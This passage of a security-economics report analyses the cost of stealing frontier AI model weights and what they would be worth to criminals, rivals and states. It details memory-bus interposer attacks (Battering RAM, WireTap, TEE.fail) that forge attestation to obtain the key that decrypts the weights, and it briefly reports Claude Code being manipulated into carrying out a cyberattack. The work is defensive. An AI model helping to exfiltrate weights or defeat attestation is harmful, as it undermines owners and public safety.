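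In the invented case above, the 37 per cent ceiling would limit the owner's spending to about $740,000, against a total expected loss of $22 million. Gordon and Loeb would not recommend applying the ceiling here. Their model counts only the firm's own loss, and they say it isn't meant for national or public assets or for potentially catastrophic losses, because a decision-maker facing catastrophe would pay extra to avoid the risk.

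The ceiling also depends on the shape of the curves and on there being no fixed costs. Relaxing one of the model's conditions can bring the best level of spending close to the whole expected loss. The model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but for weights, that chance rises with their value and falls as attacks become harder. Good protection can therefore prevent attempts as well as defeat them.

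Gordon and Loeb anticipate the replication problem in a footnote. In their example, two independent threats have an 80 and a 90 per cent chance of occurring, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a breach if it occurs. The combined risk is 16.28 per cent, slightly less than the sum of 8 and 9, because they assume that a second breach adds no further loss, which is fairly accurate for stolen weights.

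Anderson and colleagues suggest that a company may invest in defences to the extent that this reduces its own direct costs, while a government might fund collective defences as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar in direct and indirect losses. GPUs complicate this division because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA decide how much physical protection to build in, but would bear little of the owner's loss or the wider harm.

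### The other ways in

A cheap physical attack matters less if the thief has a better alternative. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, bribing or blackmailing employees, and placing someone in a job at the company.

A thief may do better with a more expensive attack if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physical attack costs $500,000 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while bribing an engineer costs $2 million and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. For weights worth $5 million, only the physical attack pays. Above $15 million, the bribe is the better choice, because the extra ten percentage points are worth more than the extra $1.5 million. As the weights become more valuable, reliability matters more to a thief, and the high cost of an attack becomes less of a deterrent.

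Attackers also switch methods when defenders block one. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Similarly, when an AI company trains its staff, restricts access to the weights and turns on confidential computing, remote theft becomes harder, and a physical attack may become the best remaining option. Excluding physical attacks from a threat model is therefore easiest to justify for companies whose other security is poor.

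The best route also depends on the attacker. An interposer could easily be the cheapest route for a data-centre technician who has no login at the AI company and knows nobody there.

### When the attacker is a state

Herley's analysis covers only criminals who want money. Almost every term in the break-even condition changes when the attacker is a state. The gain may be military or strategic, with no market price to limit it. The state doesn't need a buyer, and it can shield the people involved from prosecution at home.

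A state's costs are different too. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser. States maintain such tools and use them repeatedly, so each additional operation costs much less. In the formula, a state has already paid F, perhaps for some other purpose, and decides mainly by c and the expected penalty. A laboratory for analysing chips could be reused in the same way.

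States still have to be selective about which operations they carry out, because skilled people are scarce and a discovered operation can expose a technique and cause a diplomatic crisis. According to RAND, even the most advanced states carry out their most highly resourced operations infrequently. The break-even condition still applies to states, but an outsider can't reliably estimate its values from market prices.

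An attacking state may face the smallest expected penalty when the servers are on its own territory. A government that can order a data centre to admit its engineers doesn't need to bribe a technician or hide from the guards. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

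## What stolen frontier weights are worth

The break-even condition depends heavily on G, the value of a successful theft to the thief. Stolen frontier weights have no published price, so any estimate of G has to start from something else that people have measured. The options range from the cost of one training run, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, to the market value of a whole AI company, which can exceed a trillion dollars. Most of these figures measure what the owner has spent or is worth, and a thief would usually gain much less.

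### The final training run

The simplest method is to value the weights at the cost of the computing that produced them. A VentureBeat article on NVIDIA's encrypted GPU racks does this, with the example of companies that spend $50 million or $500 million on a training run.

By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. Poleg warns that these estimates are very uncertain. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs were growing two- to threefold a year and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher growth rate of 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive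 run would rise from $300 million to $1 billion in about a year.

This method leaves out salaries, data and the experiments that came before the final run. It also treats a past expense as a present value. For a thief who could train a comparable model instead, the relevant figure is what training would cost now, which falls quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, says that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips also deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. If both trends continue, the cost of reproducing a given model falls by a factor of about four every year. A run that cost $500 million would cost about $120 million a year later and $28 million after two years.

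### The full cost of development

The final training run is a small part of what an AI company spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data and basic research. They also found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took up 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

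Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, not counting the cost of serving customers. Epoch calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives firmer totals. It shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The total appears to cover both research and serving customers. If research took 60 per cent, the share implied by Epoch's estimate for 2025, Anthropic spent $5.4 billion on it in six months. The true share is probably lower, since revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period and compute spending less than fourfold.

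This is the best support for saying that frontier weights are worth billions. But a research budget pays for several models at once, and for work on the next ones. Much of it buys knowledge that is held in code, documents and researchers' heads and doesn't come with the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but a thief would still have to work them out.

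A follower can also skip many of the failures that the leader paid for. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works might replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Most thieves would therefore save much less than the full development budget, which is close to what the owner spent.

### The revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year. If the company replaces its main model every six months, one generation could bring in over $30 billion.

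The companies spend most of this money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses in the same quarter were $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025.

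Gross profit, the revenue left after paying to serve customers, is a better measure. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 uses a gross margin of 40 per cent. At that margin, Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter implies a gross profit of about $27 billion a year across all its models.

A thief doesn't get the customers, however. Rijo writes that more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. They bought support, security commitments and a supplier they could sue, so few would move to an anonymous seller offering the same model at half the price.

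### The company's valuation

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When Anthropic went public in November, it sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026). They closed the first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026).

These prices are a poor guide to the value of the weights. The 17 per cent gain on the first day added about $250 billion to Anthropic's value, although the model had not changed. The valuation also depends heavily on how shares are counted. For the same price range, *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) gives a maximum of $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives $1.4 trillion because it includes stock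 options and restricted stock. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some people had suggested $2 trillion weeks before.

Someone who copied the weights would not acquire anything close to a trillion-dollar company. A share price mostly reflects expected profits from models that don't exist yet. It also reflects the company's staff, brand, contracts for future computing and, in Anthropic's case, $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on revenue quality, capital efficiency, compute independence, governance and the durability of its "moat" (its protection against competitors). Only the last depends closely on how good the current model is, and it counts for 20 per cent of the score.

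### The value to a state

A state may want the weights for espionage, cyberattacks, weapons research or its own AI industry. The weights have no market price, but one estimate of their value to the state is what it would pay to get the same capability by other means.

Stealing weights mainly saves a state time. If its companies are six months behind, the weights close that gap, at least for uses that need only a finished model. Six months of research computing at OpenAI's 2024 scale cost $2.5 billion, which is a rough guide to what the theft is worth. That figure could be too high, because the state gets a good model without the researchers and methods needed to produce the next one. It could also be too low for a country that can't buy enough advanced chips, since it may be unable to train such a model at any price.

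Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and write that stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques behind the models, could let adversaries make years of AI progress in less time. This applies to stolen weights only to the extent that they reveal those techniques. The method also omits the value of what the state does with its six months. That could be worth far more than the computing the state saved, or nothing if its agencies are slow to use the model.

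### What the thief still needs

A thief who wants to compete with the original owner needs very many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was equivalent to two to three million. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

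Private use is much cheaper. Running one copy of the open-weight Kimi K3 on 32 H200s would cost roughly $420,000 to $840,000 a year at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the price Denain and Wu assume for the somewhat weaker H800. A closed frontier model may need more GPUs, but a large intelligence service could probably afford to run even a thousand copies. The shortage of computing power therefore limits a commercial thief much more than an intelligence service.

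Software is a similar problem. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building the system that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. The system reduces costs, and a competitor without it would have thinner margins. A thief with a single type of GPU doesn't need most of it, since free programs such as vLLM already run models with trillions of parameters. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, and if it is unusual, skilled engineers could need weeks or months to adapt the free software. A thief who copied the whole memory of a running server might also get some of the necessary code.

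A company that openly offered a stolen model would also risk prosecution and an order to shut the service down. In the United States, stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, and so is knowingly buying a stolen one.

The owner would still have to prove the theft. Denain and Wu give little weight to the fact that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, because a model can learn to do this from web text. An unaltered copy would be easier to recognise, since its answers would closely match the original's. A company that used the stolen model only internally, or retrained it before release, would run a much lower risk. If the courts in the company's home country won't enforce the owner's claim, its legal risk there could be close to zero.

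### Free and cheap substitutes

A thief gains the difference between the stolen model and the best alternative, which may be free. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so a criminal can get help writing malicious software without stealing a model.

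That lag applies only to cybersecurity, and a thief may care about something else. Six months can also matter a good deal. On Epoch's general index of capabilities, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or about seven points every six months. Before then, that much progress took more than a year. But this gap is still much smaller than the gap between having a model and having none, which is the gap we assume when we value weights by their development cost.

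A rival can also copy a stronger model by distillation, sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. If each exchange had cost ten cents (an invented price), the campaign would have cost about $1.3 million.

Distillation reproduces behaviour imperfectly, and the company selling access can block accounts it suspects. The copier also needs a decent model already and must pay for the training. It is unclear how much distillation saves. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learned from others' experiments. Z.ai did not spend a larger share, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

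A rival AI company has a strong reason not to steal the weights, because it can distill the model cheaply through the public service. A physical attack is worthwhile only if it gives the company something the public service doesn't.

### What makes a copy worth more

The clearest benefit of stealing the weights is that the owner can't supervise how the thief uses the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into carrying out a large cyberattack. VentureBeat reported that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers had to trick the model into helping, on a service that Anthropic could monitor. With the weights, they could have trained the model not to refuse and run it on their own servers, out of Anthropic's view.

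An open-weight model gives an attacker the same freedom, so the extra value of stolen frontier weights comes from combining that freedom with the strongest capabilities. Those capabilities matter most when defenders also use the best models, because a six-month lead could determine whether the attacker or the software's maker finds a flaw first.

A thief can also train the model further, specialising it for a particular language, weapon system or scientific field at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The thief could also distil the model with no limit on the number of requests. Distillation is more efficient with the weights, because they reveal information that the model's answers don't, including the probability it gives to every possible next word.

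Models that speed up AI research may be the most valuable. In its filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If that plan works, a stolen model could help the thief build its successor. The thief would still need computing power for the experiments, which again favours a large company or a state.

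An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a public one, because outsiders can't distil it and open-weight developers can't study its behaviour. If a thief takes a model six months before its release, and open-weight models reach its level six months after the release, the thief has a year's lead over them. Stealing the same model at release would give a lead of only six months. An attack on a cloud server can only expose an unreleased model if the company trains, tests or uses it there.

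### A lead that fades

A stolen copy lasts, but its commercial value falls as newer models appear. Anthropic's revenue growth, which fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, is some evidence of this. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's and others', but acknowledges that the season and customers' concerns about data retention may also have contributed. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue. If a few months of relatively weaker models can slow the owner's growth, a thief who can't update the model should expect a larger effect on revenue.

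Suppose a stolen model's advantage over free alternatives is initially worth $1 billion a year to the thief, and that this rate halves every six months. After t years the rate is $1 billion × 2^(−2t). Adding it up over T years gives

$1 billion × (1 − 2^(−2T)) / (2 ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Over two years the total is $676 million.

| Period after the theft | Yearly rate at the start | Value gained in the period | Running total |
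|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | $1,000 million | $361 million | $361 million |
| Months 7–12 | $500 million | $180 million | $541 million |
| Months 13–18 | $250 million | $90 million | $631 million |
| Months 19–24 | $125 million | $45 million | $676 million |

If the advantage never faded, the two years would be worth $2 billion, about three times as much. With fading, keeping the copy forever would add only $45 million to the two-year total. More than half the value comes in the first six months, so a thief who needs six months to reconstruct the weights and get them running would gain only $315 million by the end of the second year. One who needs a year would gain $135 million.

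The assumed six-month half-life may be too long. The cybersecurity comparison suggests that open-weight models fully catch up after six and a half months. If the advantage over them declined steadily to zero over that period, the total would be about $270 million.

For some uses, though, the benefit outlasts the lead. A state that uses the model in its first month to break into foreign networks may keep that access for years, and a developer that uses it to build a better model still has that model after the lead ends. In these cases, the first few months could account for nearly all the value, which the formula would understate.

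### A criminal, a rival company and a state

The ranges below are judgements based on these figures, since there are no recorded sales to check them against.

A reasonable range for what stolen weights are worth to a criminal is from nothing to a few tens of millions of dollars. Using the model for fraud or hacking earns only the extra money it brings in compared with a free model. There are few possible buyers, so they can demand a steep discount. The criminal could instead demand money from the owner by threatening to publish the weights, and the owner stands to lose far more than the criminal could earn from using them. But the owner couldn't verify that the criminal had deleted every copy, so paying would offer little protection. A buyer who had commissioned the theft might pay more, but then the relevant budget is the buyer's.

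A rival company might gain anywhere from tens of millions to a few billion dollars. If it used the weights to win business equal to 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, it would take in about $3.4 billion a year. At a gross margin of 40 per cent, it would spend $2 billion of that on serving and keep $1.4 billion. With the six-month half-life, its gross profit would total around $920 million over two years. To make $5 billion, it would need to start with revenue equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's and somehow keep the source of its model secret. These totals are on the high side, because the company could have earned part of the money with an open-weight model.

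Using the weights only for research is safer. If the theft saved six months of research computing, it would be worth up to $70 million to a company with MiniMax's budget and up to $2.5 billion to one that spends as much as OpenAI did in 2024. Leading companies would save much less because they already have comparable models.

Cloud companies are the rivals best placed to profit from stolen weights. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing while competing with it. They have the chips, customers and engineers that other thieves lack. But they have also invested heavily in Anthropic, so a theft would put those investments and their reputation as hosts at risk.

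Stolen frontier weights could be worth from a few hundred million dollars to more than ten billion to a state. The low end applies to a state whose own companies are only months behind, or whose agencies would use the model mainly for routine work. A state that is far behind, has enough chips to run many copies and wants the model for cyber operations could reasonably value the weights in the billions. Their value could exceed ten billion if the model greatly speeds up AI research or gives a decisive military advantage, and the financial evidence sets no upper limit in that case.

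Stolen frontier weights could plausibly be worth billions to some states and a few large companies, mostly in the first months after the theft. They are worth at most a hundredth of that to a data-centre technician acting alone.

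## Laboratory attacks on the server's memory bus

The economic argument depends on physical attacks being expensive. In 2025, two academic groups tested this assumption on the easiest target, the server's memory modules, using interposers they had built themselves. KU Leuven and its partners in Lübeck and Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, then extended it to the newer DDR5 memory as TEE.fail. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's TDX, which protects confidential virtual machines.

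| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Target | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Alters addresses | Records traffic | Records traffic |
| Cost of parts | Under 50 euros | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Brief access | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Main result | Protected data, broken AMD attestation | Intel attestation key | Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

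These attacks matter for model weights because they let an attacker fake the attestation required to release the key to the weights. None of them touched a GPU's memory.

### Why patterns show through the encryption

The three attacks share a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data:

C = E(K, a, m)

Here m is a 16-byte block of data, a is its address and K is the key. The formula has no random element or counter, so encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

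Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer in a block whose other bytes never change. Someone recording traffic on the memory bus sees the same ciphertext on Monday and Tuesday and a different one on Wednesday. They can't decrypt either, but they know that the answer changed on Wednesday. If they learn the answer for any one of those days, they know it for all three.

Secret keys can leak in a similar way. Programs often process a key a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which of a small set of known values to read next. An observer who can recognise each value by its ciphertext learns the bits, and eventually the whole key.

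*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The older SGX's encryption changed with every write. According to a poster by the TEE.fail team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up to raise SGX's limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Pattern matching works much less well on the weights. A block holds 16 one-byte weights. Even if each weight took only 16 different values, a block could contain 16^16 combinations, or about 18 billion billion. The attacker would also need a separate dictionary for each address, and a trillion-parameter model fills 62.5 billion blocks.

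Encryption does not guarantee that model weights stay secret. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying patterns in ciphertext. But on a confidential GPU server, the CPU mostly passes the weights along, and the calculations that might reveal them happen inside the GPU. An attacker with access to the memory modules would therefore do better to try to steal a key.

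### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM grew out of BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same KU Leuven team. BadRAM made a processor treat two addresses as separate when both led to the same place in memory, so an attacker could use one address to reach data that the processor protected only at the other. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment at $10. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicate addresses when the server starts.

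The newer interposer gets past this check because it behaves normally during start-up and creates the duplicate addresses once the server is running. An attacker can then use the second address to capture or replace ciphertext. The processor accepts old ciphertext put back at its original address because the encryption does not indicate when the data was written.

AMD describes the attackers as privileged, with physical access to the motherboard, so an interposer alone isn't enough. KU Leuven's Jo Van Bulck speaks of "limited physical access", which fairly describes what a technician has. Intel and AMD both replied that the attack was out of scope.

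WireTap's interposer records memory traffic without altering it. The researchers used it on a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and extracted the key that the server uses to sign its attestations. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost at about $1,000, including the logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key takes at most 45 minutes. Intel again called the attack out of scope.

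With the stolen key, the team could forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how they used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data inside SGX. The network then sent them the seed that protects its secrets. An AI company that releases the key to its weights after an attestation check relies on much the same procedure.

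### TEE.fail

The first two attacks needed older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on more recent servers. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel server by observing a single signing operation. Intel's system rated the server "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. The stolen key could sign attestations for software running on any computer, without a TEE. In one test, they forged a report with nonsense measurements, and it still passed at the highest level.

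The results on AMD were narrower. AMD's latest server processors can stop the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the bus. The team used this access to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk's timeline credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD processors, but the team's poster describes this only for Intel.

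The team also showed that protecting the attestation key would not be enough. Every validator on Secret Network holds the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one node's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without the attestation key. Model weights are in a similar position, because every server that runs a model needs access to the same secret.

Accounts differ on how long the attack takes. The poster gives no time, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes, and Schneier's post gives three minutes, which may leave out part of the work. Both times are short enough for a routine maintenance visit, but they can't include the months of preparation.

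Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't repair the encryption on existing processors. AMD considers the attack out of scope and won't fix it either, but it doesn't apply that rule consistently. In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, that it also considered out of scope. The practical difference is probably that firmware can fix that problem but not the memory encryption. Sakurai thinks it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

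### How a stolen CPU key reaches the GPU

To check a confidential GPU server, a customer needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on an Intel server with Blackwell GPUs, this evidence is a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. The customer also wants to know that the virtual machine is using that GPU, but Wombatech reports that NVIDIA's GPUs don't bind their reports to a specific virtual machine.

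TEE.fail exploited this gap by running software without any TEE protection and using the stolen Intel key to sign a statement that the software was inside a genuine confidential virtual machine. For the other half of the evidence, it used a valid report from a GPU in a different computer. Both reports passed, although neither described the machine running the software.

They tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running programs in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. A user of either would have believed the computation was confidential while the operator could read everything.

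In this attack, the attacker tricks the customer into sending secrets to an unprotected machine. The researchers therefore did not need to break NVIDIA's encryption, extract a GPU's signing key or open its package. The attack works even if HBM is as hard to read as NVIDIA believes.

Tying the GPU's report to a virtual machine would stop the borrowing, but it would not fully protect a model owner. The weights pass through the CPU in plaintext on their way to the GPU, so someone who can fake the CPU's half of the evidence could receive them before a GPU is involved.

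### Releasing the key to the weights

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key management system encrypts the data key with the public key in the attestation document. An attacker who forges the document can insert their own public key and decrypt the data key the system returns.

A forger who also has the encrypted weights can decrypt the entire model on an ordinary computer. Dividing the model among eight or 16 GPUs doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted file in storage contains all the slices. A malicious cloud operator probably has that file already, while a technician or an outsider would need to copy it.

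The attacker might not have to enter the building where the model runs. If the key management system accepts any genuine, fully updated Intel server, the attacker can buy one, extract its attestation key at leisure and use it to request the weights. Guards at the data centre would not prevent this. For a model owner, this is the worst consequence of the 2025 attacks, but also the easiest to prevent.

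The owner can keep a list of approved processors. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the owner's software compares that certificate with the attestation report. This works even if the report is forged, because the chipmaker's own certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from. In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, the comparison added about five milliseconds.

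Chuang and colleagues also recommend approving individual processors or verifying their location. Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company. Adoption has been uneven. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft signed a statement that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud, but Google had no equivalent for its standard confidential virtual machines.

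A list of approved servers means the attacker needs a key from a machine in the guarded building, but it doesn't protect against people who work there. Sakurai explicitly assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the organisation's machines. A technician who extracts the key from one approved server could take it home and impersonate that server until somebody noticed and revoked the approval. The owner should therefore also reject key requests that come from an unexpected network or that don't match a server it has just started.

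The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the major confidential computing services as essentially joint products of a chipmaker and a cloud company, because the cloud company has to secure the hardware. Even new designs for verifying AI models tend to assume that the hardware is physically secure. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which uses TDX and an H100 to attest to properties of generative models, treats memory-bus interposers and physical GPU swaps as out of scope.

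### What the experiments leave open

The researchers took no frontier weights, and the tests described here did not include a key management system that protected such weights. The researchers worked on their own machines and on test versions of the services they attacked. Nobody was watching for an intruder, and they lost only time when an attempt failed.

A thief in a working data centre would face more obstacles. Technicians can't normally swap memory modules while a server is running, so fitting an interposer would cause an outage that the operator might investigate. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system. The interposer observes only part of the server's memory traffic, and the researchers changed the system's software so that the data they wanted would appear there. A technician without an administrator account would lack this control, which a cloud operator already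 has.

An attacker faces these obstacles when targeting an approved server in somebody else's building, but avoids them if they can use their own server, which is why the approved list is so important.

An attacker can also forge attestation reports without physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP using only software on the host. The attack redirected traffic inside the processor, so that its security co-processor wrongly treated the system as correctly set up. It could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. An owner who switched from Intel to AMD because of TEE.fail would still need to plan for forged reports.

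### What $1,000 leaves out

Before 2025, observing a memory bus usually cost much more. Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded SGX memory traffic with a commercial analyser in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which Chuang and colleagues cite for a cost estimate of around $170,000. TEE.fail reduced this to less than $1,000 by using old, second-hand instruments.

The newer attack also obtained more information than the 2019 attack, which revealed which addresses a program used but not the data stored there. This was partly because Intel had since moved to weaker encryption on its servers. Even so, anyone who had treated $170,000 as a barrier had overestimated how much equipment an attacker needed.

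Parts are a small share of the full cost. Intel credits six people with the discovery. If each spent half a year on it and cost an employer $200,000 a year (both figures are invented), the labour would cost $600,000, or 600 times the price of the parts. They also needed servers to practise on. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run SGX or TDX, so a suitable server probably costs far more than the interposer.

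Most of this is a fixed cost in the break-even condition, and it makes surprisingly little difference when the target is valuable enough. In the earlier example, the weights were worth $100 million and the attack cost $200,000 to develop. Raising the development cost to $600,000, with everything else unchanged, increases the chance of success needed to break even from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Later attackers should also spend less than the first team did, because they know the method works and can read how it was done. Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists could carry out the attack. Their claim is more convincing for building the interposer than for the rest of the work, which included reverse-engineering how Intel spreads data across memory modules and modifying the operating system. A group that wants a frontier model's weights could presumably hire someone with these skills,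 but that would cost more than $1,000.

A thief who abandoned a complete set of parts on each of three failed visits would lose only $3,000 in equipment. The risk of discovery on each visit is a bigger problem for the thief.

For most outsiders, getting to the machine would be the largest expense. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access controls at a Google data centre, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve a chain of people who know what is going on. Each of them would need a reason to stay quiet. A cloud operator attacking its own customer avoids nearly all of this expense because it already has the servers, the building and control of the host. It would mainly have to pay a few skilled engineers and accept the risk that one of them talks.

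## The cost of reading the GPU package itself

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated opening the package of a working data-centre GPU and reading plaintext from its HBM. Jain and colleagues write that a physical probe could recover weights this way even in confidential mode, but they describe no experiment that did so. They also cite TunnelS, an attack that copies the contents of HBM from a running GPU, but it uses altered driver software, a route that confidential mode should block.

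Any price for an attack on the package is therefore an estimate based on other chips, most of them far smaller and simpler. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the attack can't be done. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, and a laboratory would probably ruin many of them. Memory modules were a much cheaper target for academics, and an intelligence agency that had succeeded would keep quiet about it.

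### Why the package is hard to open

The wires between the GPU chip and its memory stacks run through a layer of silicon and never leave the package. Gu and colleagues attribute the high risk of ruining the silicon to this dense wiring and the protective layers around it.

An H100 has 5,120 data wires between the chip and its memory. Together they carry about three terabytes a second, or nearly five billion bits a second per wire. A probe on one wire has to pick up that signal without disturbing it, and captures only one bit in every 5,120.

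Because the server reads the same weights over and over, an attacker could in principle use a single probe to record one wire at a time. If each wire took an hour, one GPU would take seven months of work around the clock, and eight would take nearly five years, by which time the model would have lost most of its commercial value. A practical attack would have to tap hundreds of wires at once, which would need custom equipment.

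Heat is another obstacle. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of tamper-resistant AI hardware, puts the heat output of one B200 at up to 1,200 watts. The cooling plate covers the back of the chip, where an attacker would want to work. Focused-ion-beam machines and electron microscopes also operate in a vacuum, where no air can carry the heat away, so they are better suited to a chip that is switched off.

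A switched-off GPU holds no weights, and Nertney explains that a reset locks the memory until the firmware has finished wiping it. But a thief could physically alter the GPU, put it into service and wait for the owner to load the model. The attestation report covers firmware and settings, so an altered GPU that still worked would probably pass attestation.

The high breakage rate matters less if the attacker opens the GPUs before installing them. A cloud operator or a corrupt supplier could open twenty GPUs, throw away the nineteen that broke and install the one that still works. The breakages would cost $570,000 but would alert nobody, because none of those GPUs was running the model.

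### What invasive chip work costs

A focused ion beam machine uses a narrow stream of charged atoms to cut into a chip or deposit metal on it. Chipmakers use these machines to find faults and rewire prototypes. University laboratories rent them for about $100 to $350 an hour. Some also supply an operator, for example at $165 an hour at the University of Washington. A single change to a circuit takes less than an hour, plus about a day to prepare the chip. At these rates, a three-hour session costs between $300 and $1,050.

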